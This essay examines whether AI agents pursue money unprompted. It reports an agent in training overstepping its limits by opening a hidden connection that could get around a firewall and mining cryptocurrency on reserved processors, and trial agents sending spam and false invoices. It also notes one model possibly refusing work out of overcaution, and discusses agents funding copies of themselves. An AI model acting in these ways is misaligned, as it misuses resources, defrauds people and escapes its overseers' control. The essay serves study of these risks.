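Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. They included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for new coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs.

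The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the developers found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it. In one episode it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone get around the firewall. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on processors that the team had set aside for training. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

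The paper omits most of the evidence needed to judge the agent's motive. It gives no wallet address, no amount of cryptocurrency and no sign that the agent received or spent any, and it quotes none of the agent's reasoning about mining. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, but they do not explain what the mining was supposed to help with. ROME's training tasks were largely about software, and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have helped with them.

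The agent may have started mining without any aim, by reproducing a familiar series of commands. The model had learned from about a million software projects, and the team also collected records of people working at a command line. Intruders often install mining programs on servers they break into, so instructions for doing this are common online. Alternatively, one of the projects may have contained malicious software that started mining when the agent installed or ran it. The logs would then still show the agent taking the first step. The developers later planted malicious files in practice tasks to teach the agent to avoid them, but the paper does not report whether they ruled out malicious software as the original cause.

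It is not certain that the model was ROME. The account appears in a section about collecting training examples, a stage at which the team ran several models. But in the same passage, the developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests that it was the model they were training. Axios asked the team and Alibaba for comment and got no immediate response.

The incident is fairly good evidence that an agent in training can misuse computers in ways nobody requested, but weak evidence that the agent wanted money. It is also little evidence that an agent could fund itself, since mining is much easier to make profitable when someone else pays for the processors and electricity.

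### Drift towards illicit income

An agent could become dangerous without acquiring any new goal. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent whose job is to bring in revenue will discover that spam, phishing or other illicit work pays better than honest work, and gradually move towards it. Unlike ordinary malware, which does what its author wrote, an agent could keep refining a scam based on what worked. The researchers also imagine an agent hiring people to distribute drugs.

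The drift could happen if the agent recorded in its notes which methods brought in money and used them more often, or if a developer retrained the model with revenue as the reward. Retraining seems more serious because it can make the model less scrupulous in general, while notes only add information about what has earned money and leave the model itself unchanged.

Whether an agent drifts into crime depends on whether crime earns more than honest work after costs. Suppose honest work earns $20 a week and fraud earns $60, but each week of fraud carries a 30% chance of losing accounts that cost $150 to replace. Fraud then earns an average of 60 − 0.3 × 150 = $15 a week, less than honest work. If the chance of losing the accounts falls to 20%, fraud earns an average of $30 and the agent has a reason to switch. Email providers and payment companies can therefore influence agents' behavior a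 good deal by closing accounts used for fraud, even if they know nothing about how the agents work.

In the trials so far, dishonest methods have not earned enough money for an agent to learn from their success. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, Qwen and Grok turned to spam and invoices within three days, before any success could have rewarded them. They seem to have arrived at these methods by reasoning from their instructions, which is faster and perhaps more worrying than a gradual drift into dishonesty.

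In Andon Labs' separate trial of 15 businesses, Fable refused to enter a false birth date and Astra refused to accept websites' terms, although both refusals slowed businesses that the models were supposed to make profitable. This is evidence that trained scruples can outweigh a goal of making money. It is better evidence than a model's answers about imaginary cases, such as when Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined on moral grounds. Scruples can also fail. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Qwen questioned its invoices but sent them anyway.

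But Astra's refusals may have come from overcaution rather than scruples, since it also turned away customers it could have served. Andon Labs' trial was too short, and produced too few sales, for the models to learn whether cheating was profitable. A model that behaves well for three days might behave differently after six months of losses. Qu and colleagues take the sensible position that training models to respect legal and ethical limits makes drift less likely but cannot rule it out.

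### Models that do not refuse

The most important refusals so far came from models that companies run on their own servers. But anyone can download an open model, and people can retrain some of them to remove their safeguards. A fraudster who wants an agent to send false invoices can use one of these retrained models instead of trying to persuade Fable.

This greatly weakens refusals as protection against deliberate crime. It matters less to whether an agent would pursue its own ends, because a model without refusals is mainly more obedient. It will send the invoices if its operator asks, but removing its safeguards does not give it a reason of its own to send them. Such an agent fits the view that people will supply the goal.

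The two questions overlap when an operator gives such an agent a vague or badly worded task. A model that decides it needs money might ask for it if it has scruples, or steal it if it doesn't. Removing safeguards could therefore make the instrumental argument more relevant by taking away the competing concerns that Thorstad's objection relies on.

Refusals in the leading models still protect people from careless operators, who use whatever model is popular and never think about safeguards. Suppose 100,000 people tell an agent to make money, and 1% of them use a model without safeguards. If the other models reliably refuse to commit fraud, about 1,000 agents might commit it, far fewer than if no model refused. But this reduction might not last. If fraud paid well enough for those agents to support themselves, they would outlast the honest ones and could pay for copies of themselves. The value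 of refusals over several years therefore depends partly on banks and platforms keeping fraud unprofitable.

### Evidence that would settle it

The best evidence would be a well-documented case in which an agent earned money and no instruction explained why. To rule out a hidden or forgotten request, investigators would need everything the agent had read, including its instructions, notes, files and web pages. They would also need records of the payments and of how the agent used the money. Spending it on the assigned task would support the instrumental argument. If the agent kept the money after the task was over, or used it to run copies of itself, an aim left by training would be a more likely explanation. The case would be much stronger if repeating the run produced the same behaviour.

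Alibaba's researchers could clear up much of the ROME case by publishing the relevant logs, naming the model, and identifying the wallet the mining program was set to pay. If the wallet belonged to a known criminal group, malicious software would be the likely cause. If the agent had created the wallet itself and written down a reason for wanting coins, the incident would deserve far more attention than it has received.

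Researchers could also test directly why an agent seeks money. They could give it long tasks unrelated to business, in a setting where it could earn money, without mentioning earning. Money would make the task easier in half the runs and be useless in the other half. If agents sought money only when it helped, they would be treating it as a means to the task. If they sought it equally often in both halves, training had probably left them with an interest in money for its own sake.

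The researchers would need many runs. If no agent sought money in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or up to 3,000 cases among a million agents. The researchers would also have to solve the problem Chopra ran into, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may not behave as it would elsewhere. Records from ordinary use would avoid this problem. Companies that run agents for millions of customers could search their logs for attempts to earn or take money that no customer had asked for, and publish how many they found and how they ruled out other causes.
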